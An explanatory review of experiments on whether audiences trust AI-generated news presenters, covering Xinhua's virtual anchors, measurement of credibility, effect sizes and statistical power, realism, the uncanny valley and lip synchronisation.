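# Do audiences trust AI-generated news presenters, and what does that imply for AI persuasion?

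## What a synthetic news presenter is and how trust in one is measured

A synthetic news presenter is an AI-generated voice, or face and voice, that reads a news script on radio, television or social media. Broadcasters, governments and networks of anonymous accounts have used them. Researchers in communication and psychology study whether audiences trust these presenters as much as human ones, and whether that trust affects what people believe or do.

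"Synthetic" here describes how the news is delivered, regardless of who wrote the script. News text composed by software is called AI-written news or automated journalism. An AI presenter can read a bulletin written by a human editor, and language models can also draft bulletins for human newsreaders. The distinction matters because much of the older evidence concerns writing. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025), for instance, reports an experiment in which 820 people read news stories with either a human or an AI byline. They were reacting to AI as an author, with no face or voice involved, so such findings apply to on-screen presenters only to the extent that viewers hold a general opinion about AI in news.

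The simplest synthetic presenter is only a voice, like the computerised voices the US National Weather Service has broadcast since 2000. A presenter with a face is either a clone of a real, identifiable person or an invented character. A voice can also be a clone. A clone starts with the reputation of the person it copies, while an invented presenter starts with none, so audiences' trust in it has to come from its looks, its manner and the station's name.

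The best-known early case dates from 7 November 2018, when the Chinese search company Sogou and the state news agency Xinhua launched an "AI virtual anchor" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. China Daily's *AI virtual anchor debuts* (2018) billed it as the world's first "human replica" host, though researchers had been working towards virtual anchors since about 2000. There were two versions, an English-speaking clone of the Xinhua anchor Zhang Zhao and a Chinese-speaking clone of Qiu Hao. According to Li, in *Xinhua News Agency debuts AI anchors in partnership with search engine Sogou*, they could work around the clock as long as human editors kept supplying text. Xinhua said they delivered the news with "the same effect" as human anchors because their speech, lips and expressions seemed realistic, but that doesn't show how audiences responded. A later 3D version could walk around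 and gesture, and broadcasters in other countries introduced their own AI presenters.

Production starts with a script, supplied by a person or a program. Users of the Sogou system could type it, dictate it or pass it through machine translation (Wang, 2018, *Sogou, Xinhua virtual anchor heralds AI era*). Speech synthesis software then turns the text into audio. For a clone, developers first train the software on recordings of the real person. Another model animates the face by locating landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids, and reconstructing the face around them so that the lips match the sounds. Sogou trained its system on sound and picture together, using footage of a live anchor, which allowed it to produce synchronised video in real time. Earlier methods created the figure first and added a voice afterwards. Finally, the producer sets the figure in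 a studio with captions and a logo, which tell viewers whose bulletin they are watching. This step needs little or no AI.

### What a viewer can trust

A viewer can trust or distrust the presenter, the report and the outlet, and each needs to be measured with separate questions. Source credibility is how trustworthy and expert the audience finds the presenter. Message credibility is how accurate and believable it finds the report, and outlet trust is trust in the organisation that broadcasts or publishes the report. The three are easy to confuse. Sundar (2008) observed in *The MAIN Model*, a chapter on how people judge digital information, that a reader may think of the website, the computer, the author or the news organisation as the "source" of an online story.

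Suppose a regional station, Harbour TV, has a synthetic presenter called Mia announce that tap water in the old town is safe again after a burst main. One viewer finds Mia stiff and rates her trustworthiness 2 out of 7, but he has watched the station for twenty years and gives it a 6, so he believes the report and fills the kettle. His neighbour takes Mia for a real person and gives her a 6, but she thinks Harbour TV repeats whatever the council wants, so she gives the station a 2 and keeps buying bottled water. A study that measured only trust in Mia would record the neighbour as the more trusting of the two. If somebody cropped out the logo and posted the clip from an anonymous account, the presenter and report would be the same, but viewers could no longer use their trust in the station to judge the report.

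### How studies measure it

Most studies measure trust with rating scales. In *Man vs. machine*, Kim, Xu and Merrill (2022) had 146 students at a US university listen to a radio-style bulletin about preparing for severe weather, read by either a professional newscaster or a text-to-speech program. The students then rated the newscaster on six pairs of opposites, such as "unreliable–reliable", each on a seven-point scale. They also rated whether they wanted to know more, such as how many tornadoes strike the area each year, and whether they intended to act, such as by downloading a tornado warning app. A stricter study would check who downloaded the app, but observed behaviour is the hardest evidence to collect.

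The measures do not always agree. In Kim and colleagues' study, students rated the human newscaster as more credible, but their intentions did not differ reliably between the two voices. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* found a similar pattern for software with a human-like figure on the screen, with larger effects on questionnaire and interview answers than on behaviour such as task performance and memory.

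Results also depend on which rating a researcher picks. Waddell tested eleven outcomes and found a significant difference on two of them, with readers rating news under a human byline as more authentic and more trustworthy. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because even if bylines made no difference, eleven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or more significant results about one time in ten. Waddell also pointed out that some earlier experiments did not report whether readers could recall the stated author. Without that check, a finding of no difference may mean that readers did not care about AI authorship or that they never noticed it.

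To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert the gap between two groups into a standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ spread of individual scores

The spread is the standard deviation, pooled across the groups. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the human newscaster averaged 5.58 for credibility and the AI newscaster 5.18. Dividing the gap of 0.40 by the pooled spread of about 1.03 gives a *d* of about 0.39. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen listener to the human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen listener to the AI about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Both averages are well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the students did not distrust the AI voice, though they trusted it less than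 the human one.

Disclosure means telling the audience, by label, caption or speech, that AI made the presenter or the report. The disclosure penalty is the fall in a credibility rating that disclosure causes when the content stays the same. Persuasive effect is the change in attitude, intention or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a comparison group that did not receive it. A presenter could lose half a point of credibility without the message becoming any less persuasive, so a study has to measure both credibility and persuasive effect.

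### Rival predictions

Several theories make conflicting predictions about how audiences will react to a synthetic presenter. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that people respond to media as they do to real people and places. In one experiment, people evaluated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the evaluation than when a different computer did, much as they would spare the feelings of a person who asked about their own work. The book cites 35 such studies. Reeves and Nass argue that the response is automatic, even when people know better, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can override it with effort, but less easily when they are tired or distracted, as news viewers often are. Reeves and Nass also held that people are unaware of these responses and cannot report them in a survey, which is a problem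 for this field because it relies on rating scales.

In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (2021), Lombard and Xu later proposed that a face, eye gaze, gesture or human-sounding voice can each be enough to set off a social response, while a machine-sounding voice is a weaker cue. The claim is that viewers would judge a synthetic presenter on the same grounds as a human one, such as apparent expertise and manner. They could still distrust it, as they do many human presenters. Some evidence goes against so strong a view. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who expected to deal with a robot anticipated less of a social encounter than people who expected a human, although their impressions of the robot improved once they had met it.

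Sundar's MAIN model starts instead from mental shortcuts. It describes four features of digital media (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability) that supply cues, which trigger rules of thumb for judging quality quickly. One such rule is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine has no ideology and so its choices must be objective. Sundar drew it from an experiment in which people rated identical online stories as better in quality when they believed that a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. This support is narrower than the idea's popularity suggests. Waddell notes that the same experiment found no such advantage for credibility, and the computer selected the news but did not write it or read it aloud. The shortcut also applies only if viewers notice that the presenter is AI. Sundar expected a human-like appearance to weaken it, so it should be weaker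 for presenters designed to look human.

Social presence is the feeling that a mediated or artificial speaker is a social being who is there with you. Sundar thought that the machine heuristic, which credits machines with objectivity, might help when the task is to select news, and social presence when the content is emotional. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) covered 152 studies of what produces the feeling and cited others that link it to trust, attraction and persuasion. Behaviour seems to matter more than photographic detail. Most of the review's tests of mutual gaze found that it raised social presence, whereas three tests of photographic realism found no effect. Interaction also raised it, and a newsreader cannot respond to viewers, so results from virtual reality and chat may overstate what a bulletin can achieve. In news, Kim and colleagues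 found that, among students who heard the AI voice, those who felt more social presence also found the newscaster more credible. But this is a correlation, and trusting a voice may itself make a listener feel more social presence.

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley hypothesis in a 1970 essay, which reached most English readers through an authorised translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). He suggested that people's affinity for an artificial figure rises as the figure becomes more human-like, drops sharply just short of full likeness, and then recovers. His example is a prosthetic hand that passes for real but becomes eerie when a handshake reveals that it is cold and limp. Movement makes the eeriness worse, and Mori described a robot whose smile turned creepy when slowed to half speed. A presenter's face moves constantly, so on this account badly timed lip movements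 could greatly reduce viewers' affinity for it.

Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, pooled 72 studies and found a large average uncanny valley effect, a standardised difference of 1.01. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 49 studies of robots but could confirm only the rise that comes before the valley. Too few of the robots looked human enough to test the valley itself, so the two results are compatible. Diel and colleagues found the largest effects, averaging 1.46, in experiments that deliberately distorted faces, and their outcomes were mostly feelings such as eeriness and dislike. Distorted faces therefore do disturb people, but experiments with actual bulletins are needed to test whether a competent synthetic presenter looks wrong enough to have this effect,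 and whether the unease spreads to the news it reads.

Applied to a presenter on screen, the theories give these predictions:

| Theory | Viewers know that the presenter is AI | Viewers take the presenter for human |
|---|---|---|
| Media equation | About as much trust as in a similar human; a label changes little | The same trust as in a similar human |
| Machine heuristic | The presenter seems more objective than a human, but less so the more human it looks | No gain, because nothing triggers the shortcut |
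| Social presence | Less trust if the knowledge makes the presenter feel less like company; a natural voice and gaze narrow the gap | Trust rises with the feeling of presence, as it does for a human |
| Uncanny valley | Unease and less trust if the figure is nearly human but flawed, or if a convincing one turns out to be artificial | No unease until something odd gives the figure away, then a sharp fall |

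An experiment that compares an AI clip with a human clip cannot easily separate these theories, because the sound, the face and the viewer's beliefs may all change at once. A cleaner design shows everyone the same clip of a synthetic presenter and labels it as AI for only half of them. Much lower ratings from viewers who see the label would count against the media equation, and lower perceived objectivity would count against the machine heuristic. Lost social presence and uncanny unease could both lower ratings, so the researcher would also have to ask viewers how eerie the presenter seemed and how much it felt like someone in the room.

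## Experiments that compare AI and human presenters directly

The most direct way to test an AI presenter is to randomly assign people to watch either a human or an AI present the same news item. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should then differ only in the presenter. Few researchers have done this with news. Journalism professor Patrick Ferrucci called the topic "so understudied outside of Asia" in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Good evening, I’m an A.I., and this is your nightly news* (2026). The results so far range from no detectable difference to a human advantage so large that it is hard to believe.

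### Ratings of credibility and trust

In the radio experiment by Kim and colleagues, 72 students heard the AI newscaster and 74 heard the human. The AI was "Samantha", a stock female voice on Apple's Mac computers. The researchers picked it because its accent was close to the human newscaster's, and set it to 200 words a minute to match her pace. They submitted the paper in February 2021, so the voice is much older than the ones broadcasters can use now. They do not report telling the students that it was artificial. Some students probably recognised a computer voice and others may not have, so the ratings reflect how the voice sounded more than what the students thought of AI newscasters.

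The human's lead in credibility, a standardised difference of 0.39, comes from a single sample, and another 146 students would have produced a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure would typically vary from sample to sample, and for two groups it is roughly:

standard error of *d* ≈ √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + *d*²/2*N*) = √(1/74 + 1/72 + 0.39²/292) ≈ 0.167

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes and *N* is the total. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 0.39 ± 0.33, or 0.06 to 0.72. At the bottom of that range, a random listener to the human would give a higher rating than a random listener to the AI about 52 times in 100, a difference too small to notice. At the top, it would be about 69 times. The interval accounts only for chance in which students took part. Kim and colleagues used one human and one AI voice,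 and a duller newscaster or a better program could have changed the result.

Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro, in *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, used video and about twice as many people, and found similar trust in both presenters. They randomly assigned 152 people to an AI-generated anchor and 154 to a human presenting the same video. However, only the AI group received a description of a technology for personalising news, so the result combines the effect of the anchor with the effect of the description. If the AI anchor lowered trust by 0.3 standard deviations and the promise of tailored news raised it by 0.3, the two groups would report equal trust. Alternatively, people who dislike being profiled might trust personalised news less, in which case the result would understate trust in the AI anchor. Giving the description to both groups, or to neither, would have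 removed the problem.

Even without this confound, 306 people are too few to show that trust is equal. With groups of 152 and 154, the standard error is about 0.114, so the measured gap has to reach about 0.22 to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. If viewers really trusted the human more by 0.2, the measured gap would fall below 0.22 more often than not, and the researchers would report no significant difference.

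| True difference (*d*) | Chance of detecting it with 146 people | Chance of detecting it with 306 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 41% | 788 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 74% | 352 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 94% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 99% | 128 |

These figures assume a plain comparison of two averages. Breviglieri and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, so their exact chances of detecting a difference would differ somewhat. The study would still probably have detected a difference of 0.4, but it would have missed one of 0.3 about a quarter of the time and one of 0.2 more than half the time.

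To show that two presenters are equally trusted, researchers would have to choose in advance the smallest difference that matters, say 0.2, and then find that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Even if the two averages in a study of this size were identical, the interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.22, which is slightly too wide. Breviglieri and colleagues conclude only that AI-generated content can potentially be trustworthy, which is a weaker claim than equal trust.

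Low power also distorts the results of studies that find a significant difference. With 146 people, a measured gap must be about 0.33 or more to be significant. If the true difference were 0.2, every significant result in the human's favour would overstate it by more than half. Kim and colleagues' 0.39 may well be too high for this reason. A true human advantage of about 0.2 would fit both experiments, so their results may not conflict.

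### Willingness to act on the news

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, students reported slightly stronger intentions after the AI newscast than after the human one. Interest in learning more averaged 4.79 out of 7 for the AI newscast and 4.61 for the human one, and intention to act averaged 3.38 and 3.25. These differences are only about 0.13 and 0.08 standard deviations, and neither is significant. The 95% intervals include a human advantage of up to about 0.20 standard deviations on the first measure and 0.25 on the second, so the experiment can't rule out a small human advantage in intentions, but it is evidence against a moderate one.

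Chen, Zeng and Qiu (2025), in *Digital anchors vs. human anchors*, found the opposite in three experiments in China. They recruited people online, excluding students, showed them a video about the government's policy on plastic pollution, and asked them to rate their intention to adopt the policy on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 128 people heard the same script from either a human or a digital anchor. Average intention was 5.89 with the human and 4.21 with the digital anchor, a gap of three pooled standard deviations (*d* = 3.0). With an effect that large, a random viewer of the human anchor would report a stronger intention than a random viewer of the digital one about 98 times in 100. The effect is twice the average that Diel and colleagues found for deliberately distorted faces, though they measured eeriness rather than support for a policy.

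The effect is so large partly because people within each group gave unusually similar answers. The spread of scores was 0.59 in the human group and 0.53 in the digital group, compared with 1.79 and 1.46 for intentions to act in the weather experiment. With a spread of 1.5, the same gap between groups would give a *d* of about 1.1, which is still large. It isn't clear why opinions were so uniform. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect, but its direction is more certain because Chen and colleagues found it again.

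The second experiment, with 241 people, compared the human anchor with two digital ones, a simple 2D figure and a more human-like 3D one. Average intention was 6.09 for the human, 5.32 for the 3D anchor and 3.92 for the 2D anchor, so replacing the 2D figure with the 3D one closed about two-thirds of the gap. The digital anchor in the first experiment appears to have been 2D, so its poor result may be weak evidence about the presenters a well-funded broadcaster would use.

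Chen and colleagues think that digital anchors do worse because viewers feel more psychologically distant from them. Higher scores on their distance scale mean that the viewer feels closer. In the second experiment, the human scored 5.75, the 3D anchor 5.59 and the 2D anchor 2.93, with no significant difference between the human and the 3D anchor. Yet average intention was still 0.77 points lower with the 3D anchor than with the human. If closeness were the whole explanation, that gap should have almost disappeared. In the researchers' own analysis, closeness also accounted for only part of the effect.

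The third experiment, with 470 people, added an endorsement of high or low credibility to each video. With the low-credibility endorsement, the human scored 5.72 for closeness and the 3D anchor 4.45. With the high-credibility one, they scored 6.00 and 5.86, which was not a significant difference. The 2D anchor scored far lower in both cases, at 2.10 and 2.74. The more credible endorsement therefore raised the 3D anchor's score much more than the human's, which had little room left to rise.

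None of the three experiments had viewers rate the anchor's trustworthiness, so they can't show that people supported the policy less because they trusted the digital anchor less. They also don't show how much any anchor changed viewers' opinions. Chen and colleagues compared answers from before and after the video, but they first asked about knowledge of the policy and attitudes to it, and afterward about intention to adopt it. The difference between those answers doesn't measure persuasion. Asking the same intention questions of a group that watched no policy video would have provided a baseline.

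### When people judge both presenters

Some researchers ask each person to rate both a human and an AI presenter. This needs fewer people, because it cancels out the habit some have of rating everything high or low. But it also invites comparison, so an AI voice that sounds acceptable alone may sound poor right after a professional newsreader.

*AI voices reduce cognitive activity?* (Gong, 2023) compared human and AI newsreaders in a preliminary test using Chinese audio news. Each listener heard a 30-second clip read by a woman and a different clip read by a female AI voice, then rated both on five-point scales. The human clips scored higher for credibility (*d* = 1.27, 95% CI 0.40 to 2.09). Gong defined credibility as the listener's judgement of whether the content was true, so the ratings measured message credibility, not trust in the newsreader. Some of the gap could also come from the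 stories, since each listener heard a different story from each voice.

The 1.27 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.39 from the weather experiment. Gong divided the average gap by the spread of the differences within pairs, whereas Kim and colleagues' figure uses the spread of individual scores. The two methods can give quite different numbers for the same data. Gong recruited 30 people, but the reported statistics imply only ten pairs of ratings, which is why the interval is so wide. Listeners rated the human voice as more fluent by a similar margin (1.23), but not as significantly easier to understand. Gong suggests that the AI's handling of syllables and intonation lowered both fluency and credibility. If so, an AI voice that handles these better in Chinese should get higher ratings for both.

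In the main part of the study, Gong randomly assigned listeners to hear only AI or only human voices and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. Gong reports greater activity for the human voice, especially with emotional news, and suggests that this may reflect trust, but attention or surprise could produce the same signals. The statistics are also doubtful. One comparison of brain waves was barely significant (*p* = 0.046) and has 64 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations went into the test. Thirty people in two groups would give 28, whereas 33 electrodes in each of two groups would give 64, and Gong's equipment had 33 electrodes. The analysis seems to have counted electrodes as if they were people, which would make the result look much more certain than it is.

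In *Talking Heads*, a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, Hawthorne (2024) asked 100 news consumers to rate four presenters on video: a real human, a simple 2D cartoon, a 3D caricature and a realistic 3D "virtual human". Most participants strongly preferred the human and worried that virtual presenters would reduce trust in news. Sasha Mukhanova, who worked on the research for the software company Affectiva, reported in AIwire's *The Evolution of News Anchors* (2024) that participants found the human the most engaging, knowledgeable and trustworthy, and rated all three artificial presenters below "average". Affectiva had an interest in the project because it supplied the software that tracked the facial expressions of half the participants, although the results did not favour virtual presenters.

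The below-average ratings in Hawthorne's study look worse than the 5.18 out of 7 that students gave the AI newscaster on the radio, but Hawthorne's participants judged a cartoon and a caricature alongside a real newsreader, a comparison ordinary viewers never make. The design is therefore better for learning which presenter people would choose than for estimating how much they would trust an AI presenter they saw on its own on the evening news.

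### Why the results differ

The table groups the experiments by whether the audience knew the presenter was AI. None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people this, so most entries are judgements based on how the researchers describe their materials.

| Did the audience know? | Experiment | People | AI presenter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably, from a description of the technology | Breviglieri and colleagues | 306 | Video anchor | Similar trust |
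| Probably, from its appearance | Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 128 | Digital anchor, apparently 2D | Much lower intention to adopt a policy |
| Probably for the 2D anchor, less certain for the 3D one | Chen and colleagues, second experiment | 241 | 2D and 3D anchors | Lower intention, especially for 2D |
| Probably for the 2D anchor, less certain for the 3D one | Chen and colleagues, third experiment | 470 | 2D and 3D anchors | 3D felt as close as the human only with a strong endorsement |
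| Probably, from its appearance | Hawthorne | 100 | Two cartoons and a virtual human | Human most trusted |
| Unclear | Kim and colleagues | 146 | Mac computer voice | Slightly lower credibility, similar intentions |
| Unclear | Gong, preliminary test | 10 pairs of ratings | Chinese AI voice | Lower message credibility |

**Technology** is the best-supported cause of the disagreement. When Chen and colleagues switched to a 3D digital anchor but kept the policy, the outcome and the source of participants the same, the human anchor's lead shrank from 2.17 points to 0.77. However, their questions about how human-like each anchor seemed also covered its professionalism and its fit with the content. The 3D anchor may have done better partly because it looked like a more competent newsreader. Other experiments, such as those in *What Do You Think of AI?*, compare AI anchors with different looks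 and voices only with each other, so they can't measure the gap with a human.

The effect of topic is much harder to judge, because the two experiments also differed in country, medium and technology. Topic could plausibly matter. A tornado warning is useful to listeners whoever reads it, which might explain why the students' intentions did not depend on the voice. Supporting a plastics policy means going along with a government for the common good, and the messenger may matter more there. Hawthorne recommends starting virtual presenters on market reports, sports scores, weather, travel news and light stories. That advice is based on interviews with media executives and audience research, not on experiments that randomly assigned topics.

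A better design would use many stories, so that one unusual story could not decide the result. In *Study*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, Turvill describes an experiment in which 4,200 people rated short videos about 14 news events. Each event had a highly automated version, a partly automated version edited by journalists and a fully human-made version, and 100 people rated each of the 42 videos. Viewers preferred the videos that journalists had made or edited. The experiment compared production methods and did not directly test presenters, but a study of presenters could use the same design.

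Differences between samples may also matter. Kim and colleagues' students were about 20 years old on average, whereas Chen and colleagues excluded students. Muhammad Ali, a doctoral student who studies AI anchors at the University of Colorado Boulder, has found that younger viewers are more accepting of news from a machine, which fits the smaller gap among the American students. Nationality does not easily explain the results. Gong cites earlier research in which Chinese users rated AI-generated news above human-written news and Americans did the reverse, yet both Chinese presenter studies favoured the human. The studies do not show whether Chinese and American audiences differ, because no team showed the same clips in both countries.

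Research from Korea and the Arab world doesn't yet fill the gap. *The Impact of AI Anchor News* (Chae and Kim, 2024), from Sungkyunkwan University in Korea, analysed viewing figures for programmes with AI and human anchors. These figures show what people watched, but a difference in audience could come from the stories broadcasters gave the AI or from viewers' choice of programme, rather than from the anchor. *A Study on the Perception of News Users about AI News Anchors* linked Korean news users' views on the credibility of AI anchors to whether they would watch them, but it didn't assign anyone to a presenter either. *The Role of Virtual Social Presence in Arab Audience Acceptance of AI* (Abdel Haleem and Alnajjar, 2024) surveyed 540 people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia about AI in media generally, including uses such as writing reports and editing video. A person could welcome those uses but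 dislike an AI newsreader.

How disclosure affects trust remains unclear. The one experiment that gave the AI group information about the technology found no difference in trust, which would be surprising if disclosure greatly reduced it. But that information also promised personalised news, so the result can't settle the question. Findings are just as mixed for written news, where a presenter's face and voice play no part. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a 2026 review of 47 studies, found 28 with a usable result on whether attributing news to AI changes its credibility. Most of the 28 found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances.

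*AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy*, a conference paper from July 2025, sets out a plan to show Americans clips of Xinhua's AI anchors with and without a label, but it includes no human anchor for comparison. A fuller experiment would have four groups. Half the viewers would see a human presenter and half an AI one, and within each half, researchers would tell some viewers that the presenter was human and others that it was AI, then tell everyone the truth afterwards. If trust ratings depended only on what viewers were told, beliefs about AI would be driving trust. If they depended on the actual presenter, the cause would be the face, voice and delivery, and better technology could remove the difference.

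## How the face and its movement affect trust

If viewers distrust synthetic presenters because of how they look, better graphics should make them as trusted as humans. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues' 3D anchor did much better than their 2D one. The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that trust will first dip when a face looks nearly human but slightly wrong. Most of the evidence suggests that people trust a realistic presenter more than a cartoon one, though visible flaws can reduce its credibility.

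### Evidence for and against an uncanny valley

In *Research on the uncanny valley effect in artificial intelligence news anchors* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), viewers noticed small defects and oddities in AI anchors and found the anchors eerie. They also did not form an emotional bond with the anchors, and Wu and colleagues concluded from this that the anchors had fallen into the uncanny valley. The eeriness is better evidence for that conclusion than the missing bond, because many human newsreaders don't form one with viewers either, yet don't seem uncanny.

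Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, expected people to trust cartoon-like avatars more than realistic ones and found the reverse. They randomly assigned 491 adults in Germany to one of four one-minute videos about using gene therapy to treat colour blindness. The script was always the same, but the speaker was a male or female avatar, either realistic or cartoon-like. The researchers did not label the avatars as artificial. Participants rated them on five-point scales for expertise, integrity and benevolence:

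| Average rating out of 5 | Cartoon-like woman | Realistic woman | Cartoon-like man | Realistic man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.44 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.88 |
| Integrity | 3.50 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.83 |
| Benevolence | 3.41 | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.81 |

Realistic avatars scored significantly higher than cartoon-like ones on all three ratings, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations on expertise and integrity and 0.3 on benevolence. Most of that lead came from the female avatars. Realism raised the woman's expertise rating by 0.39 points and lowered the man's by 0.03. This difference between the sexes narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.061), so it may be chance. But the study used only one video of each type, so a single unappealing clip of the cartoon-like woman could account for much of the overall result.

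The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues' main findings concern eeriness and emotional connection, while Baake and colleagues measured trustworthiness. A viewer can find a presenter slightly eerie and still trust it more than a cartoon.

The German experiment also covered a narrow range of realism. On a scale from 1 (computer-animated) to 5 (real), the realistic avatars averaged 2.90 and the cartoon-like ones 2.07. Both kinds may therefore fall short of Mori's valley, in the range where his hypothesis also predicts that realism helps. Baake and colleagues accept that their avatars may not have been realistic enough to unsettle people. Two levels of realism also can't reveal a dip, because they show only whether trust rose or fell between them. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), methodologists ask for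 at least three levels, or five by a stricter standard, with separate ratings of how human each figure looks.

Better technology is a less convincing explanation for the conflict. Wu and colleagues published in January 2024, and Baake and colleagues ran their main experiment that February and March, so technology could explain it only if the AI anchors were well behind the tools of the time. The subject of the videos may matter more. People who trusted science more also tended to trust the science avatars more, and a news anchor may not get the same goodwill.

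Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of uncanniness and trust in robots, virtual characters and similar systems. Many found that uncanniness reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. The review mostly included studies in which a nearly human figure had produced the expected unease, so the mixed results suggest that people can feel uneasy without losing trust. In 42 of the studies, participants only watched or read about the figure. The lack of interaction is a weakness in research on robots, but it resembles watching the news. A bigger problem here is that 15 studies showed only still images, which leave out movement.

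### Lip movement and expression

The review also describes strong support for a narrower idea, perceptual mismatch. This is the idea that people feel uneasy when some parts of a figure look more realistic than others, as with artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. If so, a photographic presenter whose lips move clumsily could be more disturbing than a consistently drawn cartoon.

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of lips and speech affects viewers. They filmed an unknown actor presenting a seven-minute educational video about viruses, then showed 355 Americans either the original or one of three altered versions. Delaying the sound by a second made the presenter seem less vivid (an average of 4.62 out of 7, against 5.32 for the original). Viewers of the delayed version rated the message's credibility at 5.81, not significantly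 lower than for the original, and learned about as much. A competent synthetic presenter's lips should match the sound much more closely, so timing errors alone probably do limited damage to belief in the report.

In another experiment with 365 people, Wegmann and colleagues used 2023 technology to give the actor a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The synthetic face alone made the presenter less vivid but did not significantly reduce message credibility. The synthetic face and voice together reduced credibility from 6.18 to 5.64, a standardised difference of about 0.5. Part of that loss may have little to do with AI, because in an earlier experiment an ordinary ghosting filter, which laid a faint second image over the picture, lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. The fully synthetic version still scored well above the midpoint of the scale, and viewers again learned as much from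 it as from the unaltered version.

A face can move convincingly and still not suit the story. In Hawthorne's study, as Mukhanova recounts in AIwire, facial-tracking software recorded by far the most positive expressions from participants in response to a cartoon with oversized, babyish features. Yet participants judged those features totally inappropriate for news, especially stories about war and death. Mukhanova thinks they were smiling at how ridiculous the cartoon looked. A broadcaster that relied on the software alone could have mistaken those smiles for approval.

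The realistic virtual human also provoked strong reactions, but they were mostly negative and included high levels of what the software classified as fear. Mukhanova takes this as a sign that participants found the design uncanny, and also stresses how much lip synchronisation matters to a convincing presenter. These results fit Wu and colleagues' findings better than Baake and colleagues'. However, the software infers emotion from facial movements, and participants who looked frightened during a report on war may have been reacting to the war rather than to the presenter.

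Matching the expression to the story also involves the voice. *From Flat to Feeling* (2025), a study of AI avatars with 70 participants, found that people could recognise sadness from the face alone, but recognising anger depended heavily on the face and voice agreeing. A presenter could therefore look grave when reporting a funeral but seem confused when reading an angry statement in a level voice. The study tested how well people recognise emotions, so it is a guess that such a mismatch lowers trust in a newsreader.

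### What viewers expect of a newsreader

People sometimes find one presenter the most attractive but want another for the news. In each of the two experiments in *What Do You Think of AI?*, 200 people recruited online in China rated AI anchors reading a 35-second item about a summit of young scientists. The anchor was either a Sogou–Xinhua clone of a real journalist or a Japanese-style cartoon, and either male or female. Its voice was either a natural recording of a human broadcaster or the same recording with a cartoon effect. Participants found the cartoon woman with the natural voice the most attractive.

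People were generally more willing to watch an anchor they found attractive, but this link was weaker among those with a firm idea of what a newsreader should be like. These viewers were reluctant to watch the cartoons even when they found them appealing, and were more open to the clones. The clones looked about 30 and wore formal clothes, while the cartoons were youthful and lively, so viewers may have objected to the cartoons' age, dress or manner rather than their lack of realism. Testing this would require a cartoon of a middle-aged newsreader in a suit.

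Neither experiment measured trust, and the reported effect sizes also call for caution. In the first experiment, the result for gender (*F* = 2,196) implies that it accounted for about 92% of the variation in attractiveness that the other factors left unexplained, which is hard to believe for any rating of looks. In the second experiment, gender explained about 0.5% and was not significant, although the preferences for cartoon looks and natural voices appeared again.

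*New research reveals who young adults choose to deliver news* (Powers, 2026), an article for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, describes a study of 46 undergraduates at the author's university. Powers asked them to design their own news presenter on a platform that turns still images into talking avatars, and to explain their choices as they worked. Many tried to recreate a typical newsreader, with prompts such as "middle-aged white guy dressed in a suit". More of the students regularly watched podcasts than television news, but for this task they generally preferred presenters who resembled experienced, unbiased journalists.

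Others wanted somebody familiar, and a few created versions of older relatives who had told them the news when they were growing up. Most students who specified a gender chose their own, and most who mentioned race or ethnicity did the same. One Hispanic man said that he would trust the news more from someone of the same background. A presenter designed to look like a conventional newsreader would disappoint some of these students, which is an argument for letting viewers choose. But Powers recorded what a small group of students said they would trust while designing their own presenters, and they may react differently to one chosen by a broadcaster.

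The students also clearly preferred presenters that looked human. One disliked hers because only the mouth moved, a fault that good lip synchronisation would not fix. Powers notes that the technology has improved markedly since the sessions.

In the German experiment, Baake and colleagues found that people rated male avatars higher than female ones on expertise, but not significantly higher on integrity or benevolence. This fits older findings about how people stereotype human scientists. However, the researchers describe using the same synthetic voice for the male and female avatars within each condition. If they did, the voice must have suited some faces better than others, and the mismatch could have affected the ratings.

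### How well people can spot a generated face

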